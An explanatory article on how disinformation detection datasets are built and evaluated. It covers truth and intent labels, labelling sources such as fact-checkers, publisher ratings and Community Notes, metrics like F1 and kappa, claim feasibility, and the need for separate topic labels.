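# Building disinformation datasets: truth labels, topic labels, realistic class proportions and the limits of curated benchmarks

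## What a disinformation dataset contains and how it is used

A disinformation dataset is a collection of statements, posts, articles or websites, each labeled with a verdict on its truth. Researchers mostly use these datasets to train and test programs that detect falsehoods. Some also use them to estimate how much false content is circulating.

*CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, meaning a dataset that serves as a common test, built from posts on the social network X. One of its items is the claim "55 million people are living in the United States on U.S. visas." Its truth label, the recorded verdict, is False, its topic label is Politics, and its date is August 22, 2025. The claim comes from an X post to which volunteers had attached a Community Note, a short correction that X displays once enough raters with differing views find it helpful. The item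 includes the web links from that note as evidence. The public release does not include the post itself. Singh and colleagues had a language model restate what the post asserted so that a reader can check the claim without seeing the original.

The date and speaker of a claim can matter as much as its words. In a speech on June 16, 2015, Donald Trump said that US gross domestic product had been below zero in the last quarter, and that it was "never below zero". Jacobson (2015), in *Donald Trump gets claim about U.S. GDP doubly wrong*, rated this Pants on Fire, the lowest rating used by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Without the date of the speech, a reader can't tell which quarter Trump meant.

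The first disinformation datasets were very small. Vlachos and Riedel (2014), in *Fact Checking*, judged only 106 of 221 statements already checked by journalists at PolitiFact and the British broadcaster Channel 4 to be suitable. They dropped predictions, claims about causes, and verdicts based on data that was not available online. They also left out the journalists' written analyses, because the wording tended to reveal the verdict. In 2016 Ferreira and Vlachos, in *Emergent*, released 300 rumours with 2,595 news articles about them. Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, then published LIAR, a set of 12,836 PolitiFact statements, arguing that fewer than a thousand examples were too few for machine learning. D'Ulizia (2021), in *Fake news detection*, reviewed 27 available datasets. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*,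 catalogued 75 in the survey's final 2025 version, with about 120.9 million observations in total, though they found serious quality problems in most of those they examined closely. The raw material has grown too, and the archive Fact-Check Insights now holds 260,863 entries from 1,007 fact-checking organisations, according to *RCMN* (2026).

### Falsity and intent

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads in order to deceive. Most disinformation datasets are really datasets of misinformation, used here in the broad sense of false or misleading content regardless of intent.

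Usage of "misinformation" and "disinformation" varies. The European Commission uses "misinformation" for content that people share without harmful intent, and its definition of disinformation covers intent to gain economically or politically as well as intent to deceive. Sharma, Qian and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Fake News*, also distinguish the two words by intent, but define "fake news" regardless of motive. Bleyer-Simon and Reviglio (2024), in *Defining Disinformation across EU and VLOP Policies*, compared the three most influential European definitions and found that all of them include intent, which they note is difficult, and in many cases impossible, to establish. TrustLab, a company that the Commission had asked to assess its code of practice on disinformation, wrote "mis/disinformation" throughout to avoid judging intent.

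*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) tested whether a program can detect intent to deceive from text. People were asked to argue in writing for a given statement and to report what they believed. A text counted as deceptive if its writer was arguing against their own belief, whether or not the statement was true. Somebody who thinks the sun circles the earth would therefore be deceptive in arguing that the earth circles the sun. Models that had done well on older deception datasets performed close to chance on this one. The writers had little at stake and were following instructions, so the result may not carry over to professional propagandists. However, the experimenters could ask their writers what they believed, which a person labelling a stranger's post usually cannot do.

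Datasets with labels for intent are rare. *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (2026) describes what its authors believe to be the first English dataset in which people labelled both disinformation and the malicious intentions behind it. The visa claim is more typical. Its label is False, and nobody recorded whether the person who posted it was lying or had misread a statistic.

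### What gets a label, and for which task

A truth label can apply to a single sentence, like the visa claim, or to something much larger. *SoK* (Xiao and Mayer, 2023) sorts 248 papers on automated detection by the smallest unit each method classifies: claims, articles, user accounts, networks of accounts, or websites. In this scheme, a claim has at least a subject, a predicate and an object, and an article is news-style writing of at least 100 words.

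Posts fit this scheme awkwardly, because one post can hold several claims. Singh and colleagues describe a post that repeats a rumour about a bank collapse, admits that its author cannot verify the rumour, and then asserts that JPMorgan disclosed $4.875 billion in silver losses in a filing of December 27, 2025. According to the Community Note, JPMorgan made no such filing. A single verdict on the post would cover both the careful part and the false part. Singh and colleagues therefore label individual claims, and get two from the post and its note: a false one about the December 27 filing, and a true one, taken from the note, about an earlier filing that did not mention silver. The same difficulty is larger with websites. Sharma and colleagues warn that not every article from a site on a list of fake-news outlets is fake.

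The right unit depends on the task, and there are three main ones.

According to D'Ulizia, most detection research treats the problem as text classification, in which a program sorts a piece of news into one of two classes, fake or real. The input can be a claim, a post or an article.

A dataset for claim verification should also include evidence, or pointers to it. Vlachos and Riedel defined fact-checking as assigning a truth value to a claim made in a particular context, and they doubted that a program could do this from the statement alone, since the statement does not contain the knowledge needed to judge it. The Emergent dataset covers one step of this work. Journalists labelled each article by whether it supports a rumour, opposes it or merely repeats it.

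The remaining task is measuring how much of what circulates is false. This requires a representative sample, such as posts drawn at random. A collection of fact-checked claims is a poor substitute because journalists choose which claims to check.

### Training, validation and test sets

For the detection tasks, researchers usually divide a dataset into training, validation and test sets. The program learns from the training set. Researchers compare versions and settings of the program on the validation set, and use the test set only after they have made their choices. The test score matters most, because a program can do well on familiar items by memorising them. Wang divided LIAR into 10,269 statements for training, 1,284 for validation and 1,283 for testing.

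How the items are divided also matters. Singh and colleagues used 12,414 claims for training and held out the most recent 3,578 for testing, reasoning that misinformation keeps changing and a test should use later claims than the training did. They also kept all claims from the same post in the same set. Otherwise a program could learn about JPMorgan's silver from one claim in training and then easily label a similar claim from the same post in testing.

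### Measuring a detector

*Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) lists the usual measures of performance, among them accuracy, precision, recall and F1. All of them come from counting four kinds of outcome. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 posts, of which 100 are false, and a detector flags 125 posts as false:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| False posts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
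| Other posts | 45 | 855 | 900 |

This table is a confusion matrix. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are false, here 80 / 125 = 0.64. Recall is the share of false posts that the detector flags, 80 / 100 = 0.80. The false positive rate is the share of the other posts that it flags, 45 / 900 = 0.05.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) ≈ 0.71

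The harmonic mean stays near the lower of the two numbers. A program that flagged all 1,000 posts would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 0.10 and its F1 only 0.18. Accuracy, the share of all posts that the detector judges correctly, is a more lenient measure. It is 93.5% here, but a program that never flagged anything would get 90%.

Many researchers report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. The detector above has an F1 of 0.71 on the false posts and 0.96 on the others, so its macro-F1 is 0.84. Two papers could therefore correctly report scores of 0.71 and 0.84 for the same detector.

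*CommunityFact* uses macro-F1 as its main measure. The small model GPT-5-nano scored 38 out of 100 when given only the claim and its date, slightly below the score of about 39 it would have got by answering "true" every time. With web search it scored 76, which supports Vlachos and Riedel's doubt about judging a statement by itself.

Many detectors also give each post a score, and whoever runs the detector chooses the threshold above which it flags. Every threshold produces its own confusion matrix. Suppose the matrix above belongs to a middling threshold:

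| Threshold | False posts flagged | Other posts flagged | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict | 50 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Middling | 80 | 45 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Loose | 95 | 270 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Flag everything | 100 | 900 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ROC-AUC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen false post higher than a randomly chosen other post, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The area under straight lines joining the four points in the table, starting from zero, is about 0.93.

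Average precision uses precision in place of the false positive rate. It takes the precision at each threshold, weights it by the recall gained since the next stricter one, and adds up the results:

0.50 × 0.83 + 0.30 × 0.64 + 0.15 × 0.26 + 0.05 × 0.10 ≈ 0.65

Guessing would score about 0.10 on this measure, because that is the share of posts that are false. The gap between 0.93 and 0.65 comes mostly from the looser thresholds, where the detector catches 95 false posts but also flags 270 of the 900 ordinary ones. That false positive rate of 0.30 lowers the ROC curve fairly little, even though the wrongly flagged posts far outnumber the false ones caught.

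### The benchmark and the world outside it

These numbers all measure performance on a test set, which contains only items that the benchmark's makers collected and kept. A deployed detector has to classify everything that people post on the service where it runs. The benchmark score is a good guide to performance on that service only to the extent that the benchmark items resemble those posts.

The proportion of misinformation in a dataset can differ greatly from the proportion in ordinary online comments. Yoo and KhudaBukhsh (2023), in *Auditing and Robustifying COVID-19 Misinformation Datasets via Anticontent Sampling*, combined five well-known COVID-19 datasets and counted 6,113 items of misinformation among 16,358, or 37%. They then drew 5,000 random comments, posted after the outbreak began, from the YouTube channels of four American cable news networks and had annotators check them.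 Only 83, or 1.7%, were COVID-19 misinformation. Yoo and KhudaBukhsh call the rest anticontent, meaning the varied ordinary content that is not the misinformation a detector is meant to find. Their examples include arguments about American football players kneeling in protest and about Novak Djokovic's expulsion from the US Open. A small dataset about COVID-19 can include little of this content.

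Even a carefully built dataset differs from the platform it is drawn from, and the care taken can increase the difference. To get items like the visa claim, Singh and colleagues kept only notes that raters had found helpful, removed those about images and video, and restricted the rest to five languages and to politics and finance. Each step makes the claims easier to check or to compare. The remaining claims come from disputes that someone thought worth correcting, and many of the true ones are the volunteers' corrections. A detector running on all of X would also have to process jokes, holiday photographs and posts about football.

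Few researchers have tested their detectors under such conditions. Of the papers in Xiao and Mayer's review that report performance figures, about 70% give an accuracy above 80% on at least one task. Among those on individual claims, only one reported results from real-time testing. Moderation on the large platforms still relied heavily on user reports and human moderators. The review stops at 2024 and has little on detectors that use large language models, so it is weak evidence about what the newest systems can do. It does cover most of the period in which researchers built the benchmarks now in common use.

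## Where truth labels come from and what they establish

A detector's test score measures how often its answers match the truth labels, so faulty labels produce a faulty score. In their survey of datasets, Thibault and colleagues distinguish four ways of producing labels. Professional fact-checkers or other experts, a crowd of non-experts, or a program can judge each item, or each item can receive its publisher's rating. Experts alone labelled 21 of the survey's 36 datasets of short claims, and crowds labelled six. Most of the nine datasets of longer texts used publisher ratings.

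### Professional fact-checkers

Journalists at organisations such as PolitiFact and Snopes choose a claim, research it and publish a verdict with an explanatory article. Dataset makers then copy the verdict as the truth label. Thibault and colleagues describe these reviews as rigorous and consistent, but give no rate of agreement between fact-checkers. The work is slow and expensive, so most claims never get a verdict, and datasets built from these verdicts include only claims that journalists chose to check.

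Verdicts can also go out of date. In September 2020, fact-checkers at the news agency AFP rated as false a claim that the label on Lysol disinfectant said it had been tested against the new coronavirus. They were right at the time, but a Lysol product was later tested against the virus. The MM-COVID dataset still lists the claim as false, but a program that looks up the claim now will find evidence that it is true.

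In some datasets, each fact-checking verdict labels many items. TruthSeeker2023 has 180,000 labelled tweets based on 1,400 PolitiFact claims, or about 130 tweets for each verdict. Keyword searches matched tweets to the claims, and crowdworkers checked the matches.

"Expert" labelling can also be much weaker than fact-checking. In *DeFaktS* (Ashraf, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2024), trained annotators marked German tweets for features that earlier research associates with disinformation, such as sensational language, poor references or opinion. They did not check the tweets against outside evidence. A tweet with any of these features counts as fake news, and only neutral tweets count as real. The annotators applied the opinion label 5,354 times, more than any other, in a set with 8,232 "fake" tweets, so many of those tweets may contain no false statement.

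Two annotators labelled 767 of the tweets independently and disagreed on only 53 about whether the tweet was real or fake. Ashraf and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 for this choice and an average of 0.56 for the detailed features. Cohen's kappa is the usual measure of agreement between two annotators:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. A high kappa means the annotators applied a rule in the same way. Here the rule was about style, so their agreement is not evidence that the tweets are false.

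### Publisher-level labels

Rating publishers takes far less work than labelling individual articles. The news dataset NELA-GT-2019 has about 1.18 million articles from 261 outlets, so one rating covers about 4,500 articles on average. According to Thibault and colleagues, experts tend to agree about which outlets are reliable. But an outlet's rating can be wrong for individual articles, and raters may mark down a good outlet because they have never heard of it.

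The errors can grow when researchers apply a publisher's label to social media posts. Sharma, Ferrara and Liu (2022), in *Construction of Large-Scale Misinformation Labeled Datasets from Social Media Discourse*, compiled lists of 1,380 unreliable or conspiracy outlets and 124 reliable ones. They used the lists to label about 14,600 tweets on COVID-19 vaccines that referred to a listed outlet. A tweet that linked to a conspiracy site to mock it would still get the site's label. When people labelled about 400 of the tweets by hand, the publisher labels correlated well with their judgements but were wrong for some individual tweets. Sharma and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which different lists gave different estimates of the amount of misinformation but similar trends over time.

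Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026), in *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, tested whether publisher labels can substitute for article labels in training. They trained BERT, an older language model that researchers often use for classifying text, on each of three datasets that they treat as having article-level labels: one from the competition site Kaggle, FakeNewsNet and ISOT. They then repeated the training with about 408,000 NELA-GT-2019 articles added, each labelled real or fake according to its publisher. These are the macro-F1 scores, out of 100, when they tested each model on a dataset other than the one it had learned from:

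| Trained on | Tested on | Article labels only | Publisher labels added |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Kaggle | FakeNewsNet | 43.7 | 57.2 |
| Kaggle | ISOT | 81.6 | 92.7 |
| FakeNewsNet | Kaggle | 46.2 | 66.5 |
| FakeNewsNet | ISOT | 48.2 | 94.0 |
| ISOT | Kaggle | 35.4 | 70.4 |
| ISOT | FakeNewsNet | 22.4 | 58.9 |

The average gain was 27.0 points. When the test items came from the same dataset as the original training items, adding the articles lowered scores by 0.7 points on average. Kishi and colleagues also used the NELA articles without their labels, by training models to give stable answers when their input changes slightly. That raised the same-dataset scores by 0.7 points but lowered the scores in the table by about 1.4 points on average. The publisher labels were therefore useful, not just the extra text.

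This result needs caution because ISOT's own labels depend on publishers. All of its real articles come from Reuters, and Thibault and colleagues class it as labelled by source. A model could therefore do well on ISOT by recognising reliable publishers, without judging whether anything is true. Without ISOT, only two rows of the table remain, though their gains are still large, at 13.5 and 20.3 points. The experiment did not measure how often a publisher label is wrong about a single article. Kishi and colleagues left NELA out of their main tests because they did not trust its labels enough, though labels too unreliable for testing can still be good enough for training.

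### Crowds and Community Notes

Crowdsourcing replaces a professional fact-checker with several non-experts, whose judgements the dataset maker combines. This is faster and easier to expand. Thibault and colleagues cite research in which crowds gave ratings similar to those of professionals, but they warn that it can be hard to screen out unreliable raters and keep the crowd politically balanced.

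The meaning of a crowdsourced label depends on the question annotators were asked. FEVER contains 185,445 claims that annotators wrote by altering sentences from Wikipedia and labelled using evidence from Wikipedia. A "supported" claim in FEVER is therefore one that Wikipedia supports, which is much easier to judge than whether a tweet about a vaccine is true.

The visa claim's label comes from Community Notes, where raters judge whether a note is helpful. A displayed note is good evidence that something was wrong with the post, but deriving a verdict on a particular claim is a separate step, for which Singh and colleagues used a language model. The absence of a displayed note means very little, because the post may be accurate, nobody may have written a note, or the raters may have failed to agree. When Twitter introduced Birdwatch, the forerunner of Community Notes, in 2021, critics worried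 about organised manipulation and politically biased raters. Requiring agreement between raters with differing views helps with both problems, but it probably leaves many of the most divisive posts without a label.

### Algorithms and language models

Labelling items with a program is the cheapest method, and there are several ways to do it. One is to generate the false items. COVID-Fact treats 1,296 claims from a Reddit forum as true and adds 2,790 claims that a program generated to be false. Nobody has to research the generated claims, but some could be true by accident, and they may not resemble the falsehoods that people spread.

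A program can also label existing items as true or false. Thibault and colleagues call the quality of such labels dubious, noting that even the best methods often matched human labels less than 70% of the time. That evidence dates from 2023, and language models have improved a great deal since. A more lasting problem is that a detector trained on another model's labels will learn to repeat that model's mistakes, and a test that uses the same labels will count those mistakes as correct.

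Sharma and colleagues combined a program with human checking. They trained a detector on their publisher labels and then looked for tweets about which it was uncertain. Their measure of uncertainty was entropy. For a detector that gives a tweet probability p of being misinformation, this is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A tweet with p = 0.5 has the maximum entropy of 1, and one with p = 0.95 has an entropy of about 0.29. High-entropy tweets most need their labels corrected, either by a person or by the model. Prioritising them saves a lot of human work, but the detector may be confident and wrong, for instance about a whole outlet that the original list misjudged, and then nobody rechecks the label. Sharma and colleagues partly address this by also considering which community of users a tweet's author belongs to. This can reveal that someone is sharing an article to criticise it,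 but it also makes the label depend on whom the author associates with.

### Label scales and what merging loses

Fact-checkers rarely use only true and false. PolitiFact has six ratings. Sharma and colleagues used seven labels, most of them adapted from Snopes: true, mostly true, mixture, mostly false, false, unproven and "debunk". The "debunk" label is for tweets that correct a falsehood, which are accurate but may repeat most of the false claim's words.

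To compare datasets, researchers have to convert these scales into a common one. Thibault and colleagues used four labels:

| Common label | Original labels that it covers |
|---|---|
| True | True, mostly true |
| False | False, mostly false |
| Mixed | Partly true or partly false, such as "mixture" |
| Unknown | Unproven, unrelated to the subject, or without information about truth |

The scheme is simple, but it puts an unproven claim and an off-topic tweet under the same label. It also preserves differences in what the original labels meant. The opinionated tweets in DeFaktS become "false" alongside claims that journalists have refuted. In PHEME, a collection of tweets about breaking news, annotators labelled each tweet as rumour or non-rumour. On the common scale, 34% of PHEME is labelled true and 66% false, although a rumour can turn out to be either.

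Even a clear rule can be misapplied. Thibault and colleagues report 52% of LIAR as true, but "true" and "mostly true" together cover at most 41% of its statements, based on the range of class sizes Wang reported. The conversion probably also counted "barely true" as true, although PolitiFact gives that rating to claims that are mostly false. Anyone using a merged dataset would do well to keep the original labels and check how many items moved into each new class.

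Reducing everything to true and false loses still more information. *DariMis* (Baktash, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) labels 9,224 YouTube videos in Dari, one of the main languages of Afghanistan. It classes 22.6% as misinformation, 17.4% as true and 60.0% as partly true, meaning that the video had accurate elements but exaggerated them, left things out or put them in a misleading context. With only two labels, the share of false videos would depend on how the dataset's maker treated the 5,535 partly true ones. It would be 83% if they counted as false, 23% if they counted as true and 56% if they were dropped.

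The choice matters in practice because the annotators also rated how much harm each video could do. They rated 56% of the misinformation videos as medium or high, but only 22% of the partly true ones. However, there are so many partly true videos that they account for more of the potentially harmful ones, 1,206 against 1,163. A detector trained to treat "partly true" as true would therefore learn to ignore about half of the potentially harmful videos. It would miss a smaller share of those rated high for harm, since 377 of those 447 are in the misinformation class.

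The middle category is also the hardest to apply, and annotators had most trouble with accurate facts given a slight slant, which could count as true or partly true. Their kappa was 0.71. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which would be about 44% with classes of these sizes, so this score corresponds to agreement on about 84% of videos. Baktash and colleagues interpret it as agreement on about 70%, which overlooks that correction.

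*MisSpans* (Liu, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) labels spans of text within sentences. Two annotators compared 280 fake news stories with real stories on the same subjects and marked the shortest stretches of text that departed from the real versions. One fake story claims that almost 70% of US colleges and universities had seen an increase in international applications of at least 1% in two years. The real story was about a survey of 250 schools, in which nearly 40% of those responding reported a drop. The annotators marked six separate spans in the fake story's sentence. Three contradict the real story: the 70%, the reference to all US colleges and the word "increase". Two add details that the real story lacks, and the sixth is a misspelling of "received". A single label of "false" would hide these differences and the fact that the survey was real.

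Not every marked span is false, though, because the annotators could use only the paired story and would count a true detail missing from it as misinformation. Span boundaries are also hard to draw. A fake story about a Brazilian goalkeeper convicted of murder says that his "multitudes of supporters" are happy to see him "vindicated at last". One annotator marked a single long addition and the other marked two contradictions, and Liu and colleagues accept that both readings are defensible. After the annotators had settled disputes like this one, the F1 between them in a check of 30 stories was 0.85 when overlapping spans counted as a match and 0.70 when the spans had to be identical.

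### Whether a claim can be judged at all

Some claims are too vague for anyone to check their labels. Thibault and colleagues call an item feasible if it contains enough information for someone to judge its truth. Their example of an item that fails is "The senator said the earth is flat", which doesn't name the senator.

The sentence does not name the senator. The United States alone has a hundred senators at a time, and the sentence could be true of one and false of the rest. A web search might find a senator who said it, but would not show that the writer meant that senator. With a name and a date, one could check the claim by looking for the speech. But it would still be unclear whether the label applies to the whole sentence or to the statement it reports. If the senator did say it, the sentence is true even though the statement is false.

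Existing datasets contain labeling errors of this kind. MM-COVID includes a claim that Donald Trump was wrong to say that lupus patients are not vulnerable to COVID-19. The claim is labeled "false", which is correct for Trump's statement but not for the claim, since lupus patients are vulnerable.

To find out how common infeasible claims are, Thibault and colleagues had eight expert annotators, three of them authors of the paper, judge the text of 1,230 claims from 29 datasets. There were three categories:

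| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | The text is enough to judge the claim | Bill Clinton's death by poison was ruled a homicide |
| Feasible with web search | Key information is missing, but a search could find it | A law let people go running during Spain's state of alarm |
| Not feasible | The claim is too vague even for a search | COVID-19 cases are rising because testing is rising |

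All eight annotators found that at least half of the claims they saw could not be judged without a search. Searching made more claims feasible to judge, but 24 of the 29 datasets still fell below the threshold of 75% feasible claims that Thibault and colleagues set and consider generous. The five that passed were FEVER, FEVEROUS, HoVer, FaVIQ and Climate-Fever. The first three are built on Wikipedia, and FaVIQ consists of claims converted from questions that people had typed into Google. The most checkable claims are therefore mostly ones that somebody wrote or rewrote for a dataset. Claims taken from politicians and social media tend to be much vaguer.

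The annotators agreed on 76.9% of the claims that more than one of them judged, with a kappa of 0.52. A majority vote is not a good way to settle the disagreements, because two annotators may assume that they know which senator is meant when a third correctly realises that it could be someone else. Thibault and colleagues therefore calculated one figure by resolving every disagreement as "not feasible" and another by resolving it as "feasible", and used the average of the two. Even when every disagreement was resolved as "feasible", many datasets had a large share of infeasible claims.

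These results cover only the text of a claim, though a dataset may record more. LIAR, for example, also names the speaker, and a recorded date can make a claim like Trump's remark about GDP checkable. The finding applies most directly to detectors that read only the text. Longer texts did better, presumably because they supply more of their own context, although only a language model judged them.

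Detectors can still give the "right" answer for an infeasible claim. Thibault and colleagues also asked the language model GPT-4o to judge claims with the help of web search. It did better on datasets with more feasible claims (correlation 0.56). Within a dataset, however, a claim's feasibility was almost useless for predicting whether the model would judge it correctly. When it judged an infeasible claim correctly, it may have guessed, found the original fact-check or reproduced the verdict from its training data. A detector trained on the dataset can also exploit words or dates that happen to go with one label.

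### Auditing the answers that count as wrong

Labels can also cause a good answer to be marked wrong. Thibault and colleagues found examples when they ran GPT-4 with web search on several datasets and read its explanations. GPT-4's answer on the FEVER claim "Vietnam is a place" was counted as an error because its explanation was that Vietnam is a country and not just a place. In LIAR-New, a later set of PolitiFact claims, one statement was labelled false because it came from a fake video, but the statement by itself was true and the dataset's text did not mention the video.

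They then audited 100 of the model's answers on LIAR-New that disagreed with the label. Two of the authors read each statement, the model's reasoning and PolitiFact's article, and judged the reasoning valid in 55 cases, wrong in 30 and open to interpretation in 15. Among 100 answers that matched the label, they agreed that the reasoning was valid in 76 and wrong in one. MM-COVID had only 70 mismatches, and they agreed that the reasoning was valid in 39 and wrong in 3. On FEVER, where they used the older GPT-3.5, the figures were 38 valid and 34 wrong out of 100.

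If this is right, accuracy understates how well such models reason. Suppose a model matches the labels on 70% of claims and 55% of its mismatches are defensible, like those in the audit. That adds 16.5 percentage points, for a total of 86.5%. A difference of three or four points between two models could easily come from the labels. Comparisons with older detectors are even harder, because those output only a label, with no reasoning to examine. Thibault and colleagues conclude that accuracy and F1 against fixed labels are not a fair way to compare the two kinds of system, and they recommend reading at least 25 answers scored as right and 25 scored as wrong before trusting a score.

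The audit also consists of human labels, and rather unreliable ones. The two annotators independently agreed on only 60 of the 100 LIAR-New cases, with a kappa of 0.36, and in 38 of those 60 they both found the reasoning valid. The figure of 55 includes cases they jointly judged valid after discussing the other 40. With only the initial 38, the total in the example would be 81.4% instead of 86.5%. For MM-COVID, the reported agreement of 44% does not fit the counts, since agreement on 42 of 70 cases is already 60%. The annotators also wrote the paper and knew which answers the benchmark had marked wrong.

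"Valid reasoning" is also a lenient standard. The model that called the fake-video statement true had reasoned well about the sentence it was given, but its answer would have misled someone who had seen the video and wanted to know whether to believe it. The audit is good evidence that many labels do not fit their text, but weaker evidence that the model would be reliable in practice.

Automating the audit worked only slightly better than calling every mismatch valid. Thibault and colleagues had GPT-4 score how far each explanation contradicted PolitiFact's article, and chose the cut-off that best matched the human judgements. The results agreed with those judgements 68% of the time. Of the 85 LIAR-New mismatches with a clear human verdict, 55 were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored 65%.

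### Labelling intent

To label an item as disinformation in the strict sense, a dataset maker has to show that the content is false or misleading, that the person spreading it knew this, and that they wanted others to believe it. The methods above address only the first point. The other two need evidence about the person, such as private messages that contradict their public claims, an admission, a court's findings, or proof that an account belongs to a covert campaign. A credible dataset would include that evidence, label intent separately from truth, and mark intent as unknown where such evidence is missing, as it would be for nearly all ordinary posts.

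Existing labels fall well short of this. Baktash and colleagues define misinformation as content whose main claim is false, fabricated or "deliberately deceptive", so their label does not show whether the annotator was judging falsity or intent. DeFaktS is presented as a disinformation dataset, but an annotator who marks a tweet as sensational has not established that its author was lying. The dataset of malicious intent mentioned earlier labels intent separately, but that label depends on readers' interpretation, and people can sincerely repeat a story that somebody else invented to do harm.

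Intent is easier to establish when researchers commission the text. Crowdworkers wrote 240 of the 280 fake stories in *MisSpans* by falsifying real articles on request, so those falsehoods were certainly deliberate. But the crowdworkers were paid to write them and were not trying to fool the public. Velutharambath and colleagues came closest to credibly labelling one part of intent, because they asked their writers what they believed. None of these datasets credibly establishes intent for falsehoods that people posted of their own accord.

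## Topic labels and the difference between relevant and irrelevant falsehoods

Even an accurate truth label does not record what an item is about, and most people who run a detector care only about certain subjects. A health ministry that watches for vaccine misinformation has no use for false rumours about football. To build or test a detector for the ministry, a dataset needs two labels on each item, one for truth and one for topic. Suppose that 1,000 posts from a social network divide like this:

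| | False | Not false |
|---|---|---|
| About vaccines | "The measles vaccine causes autism" (20 posts) | "The measles vaccine can cause a mild fever" (180 posts) |
| About something else | "Tonight's cup final is off", when it isn't (80 posts) | "What a goal!" (720 posts) |

The ministry wants the 20 relevant falsehoods in the top left cell, the posts that are both false and about its subject. "What a goal!" goes in the right-hand column because it makes no claim and so cannot be false.

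A detector that judged truth perfectly would flag all 100 false posts, so its precision against the truth labels would be 1.00. Its precision for the ministry would be 0.20, because 80 of those posts are not about vaccines. A program that flagged every post about vaccines would match the topic labels perfectly, but its precision for the ministry would be only 0.10.

### Errors that a single label hides

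If the dataset has only truth labels, a flagged football rumour counts as a success, and nobody can tell from the score that most of the output is useless to the ministry. A test set of only vaccine posts hides the same problem, because it contains no football rumours to flag.

Some dataset makers use a single label for whether an item is vaccine misinformation. A flagged football rumour then correctly counts as an error, but the label doesn't distinguish it from other errors. Two detectors could each find all 20 relevant falsehoods and wrongly flag 30 other posts, giving both a precision of 0.40. If the first detector's 30 errors are all football rumours, the ministry can remove them with a simple topic filter. That filter won't help if the second detector's errors are accurate posts about vaccine side effects, and acting on its output would mean suppressing sound medical information.

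Keeping the labels separate also makes a dataset useful to more people. A sports newspaper could use the same 1,000 posts to look for false football rumours.

### Choosing the topics

The simplest scheme gives each item one topic. The *MC-Fake dataset*, from the National Centre for Text Mining (NaCTeM) in Manchester, does this for 28,334 news events, with a truth label in one column and a topic in another. The topics are politics, entertainment, health, COVID-19 and the Syrian war. These overlap, since COVID-19 is a health subject and often a political one. If each item can have only one topic, a false story that a footballer collapsed because of a vaccine could be labelled "sport", and a vaccine monitor would never see it.

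Allowing several topics per post avoids this. *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2026) used a language model to assign each X post several, one or none of eight topics. The topics then overlap, so anyone who wants to train on some topics and test on others has to decide what to do with posts that belong to both the training and test topics.

Topic labels can also be too broad, as "health" would be for someone monitoring claims about vaccines. *Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic* (Alam, Shaar et al., 2020) describes an earlier collection of false COVID-19 claims with nine categories, including the origins of the virus, its transmission, conspiracies, and vaccines, treatments and tests. COVID-HeRA, a dataset of 61,286 tweets from *Drink Bleach or Do What Now?* (Dharawat, Lourentzou et al., 2020), is more specific, with an index that links each tweet to the individual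 claim it discusses.

Labels this narrow can reveal weaknesses that an overall score hides. Dharawat and colleagues grouped some of the misinformation in their test set by theme and counted the tweets that every one of their neural models got wrong:

| Theme | Tweets | All models wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| The virus was artificially engineered | 72 | 56 (78%) |
| The media are spreading a COVID-19 scare | 33 | 25 (76%) |
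| False reports of death tolls | 23 | 5 (22%) |
| Trump's re-election | 9 | 8 (89%) |
| The Surgeon General's projections | 8 | 6 (75%) |

The models performed much better on false death tolls than on the engineered virus. But some of these themes have only eight or nine tweets, which is too few to conclude much. Narrow subjects also make falsehoods harder to find. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), a taxonomy of cancer misinformation on Reddit, used language models to pick out likely cases before people labelled any, because a random sample might have contained very few.

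### Deciding what is relevant

Many dataset makers use keyword searches to select for topic before annotation starts. Alam and colleagues collected 15,870 tweets in English, Arabic, Bulgarian and Dutch by searching for terms related to COVID-19. Their annotators had no label for tweets that weren't about the pandemic. The instructions give "I like corona beer", which is off topic, as an example of a harmless tweet.

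In *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026) set out to estimate how much of what people see on six large platforms in four EU countries is false. They collected most of their posts with about 100 keywords per language, on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and local politics. The keywords also brought in entertainment and celebrity news, so they used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to help remove it before professional fact-checkers judged the rest.

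The model's instructions show how much judgement it can take to decide whether a post is relevant. Relevance depends on whether the post makes a checkable claim, whether the claim concerns a subject such as health, government or the economy, and whether a reasonable reader might change their beliefs or actions after reading it. A history of photography is irrelevant, and so is a report of rising crime in a Colombian town, because it has little effect on people in Europe. A report that the American soccer league MLS had banned Lionel Messi's bodyguard is relevant, because it concerns an institution's safety rules. The fact-checkers also had an "irrelevant" label, but their definition lists sport as an example, so a post about Messi's bodyguard could pass the model's filter and still be labelled "irrelevant".

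These decisions greatly affect the results. On TikTok, misinformation made up 20.1% of the posts that the fact-checkers labelled as misinformation, credible or unverifiable, but only 11.2% of all the posts they labelled. These figures imply that about 44% of the labelled posts were in other categories, such as irrelevant, abusive or borderline, even after the filtering.

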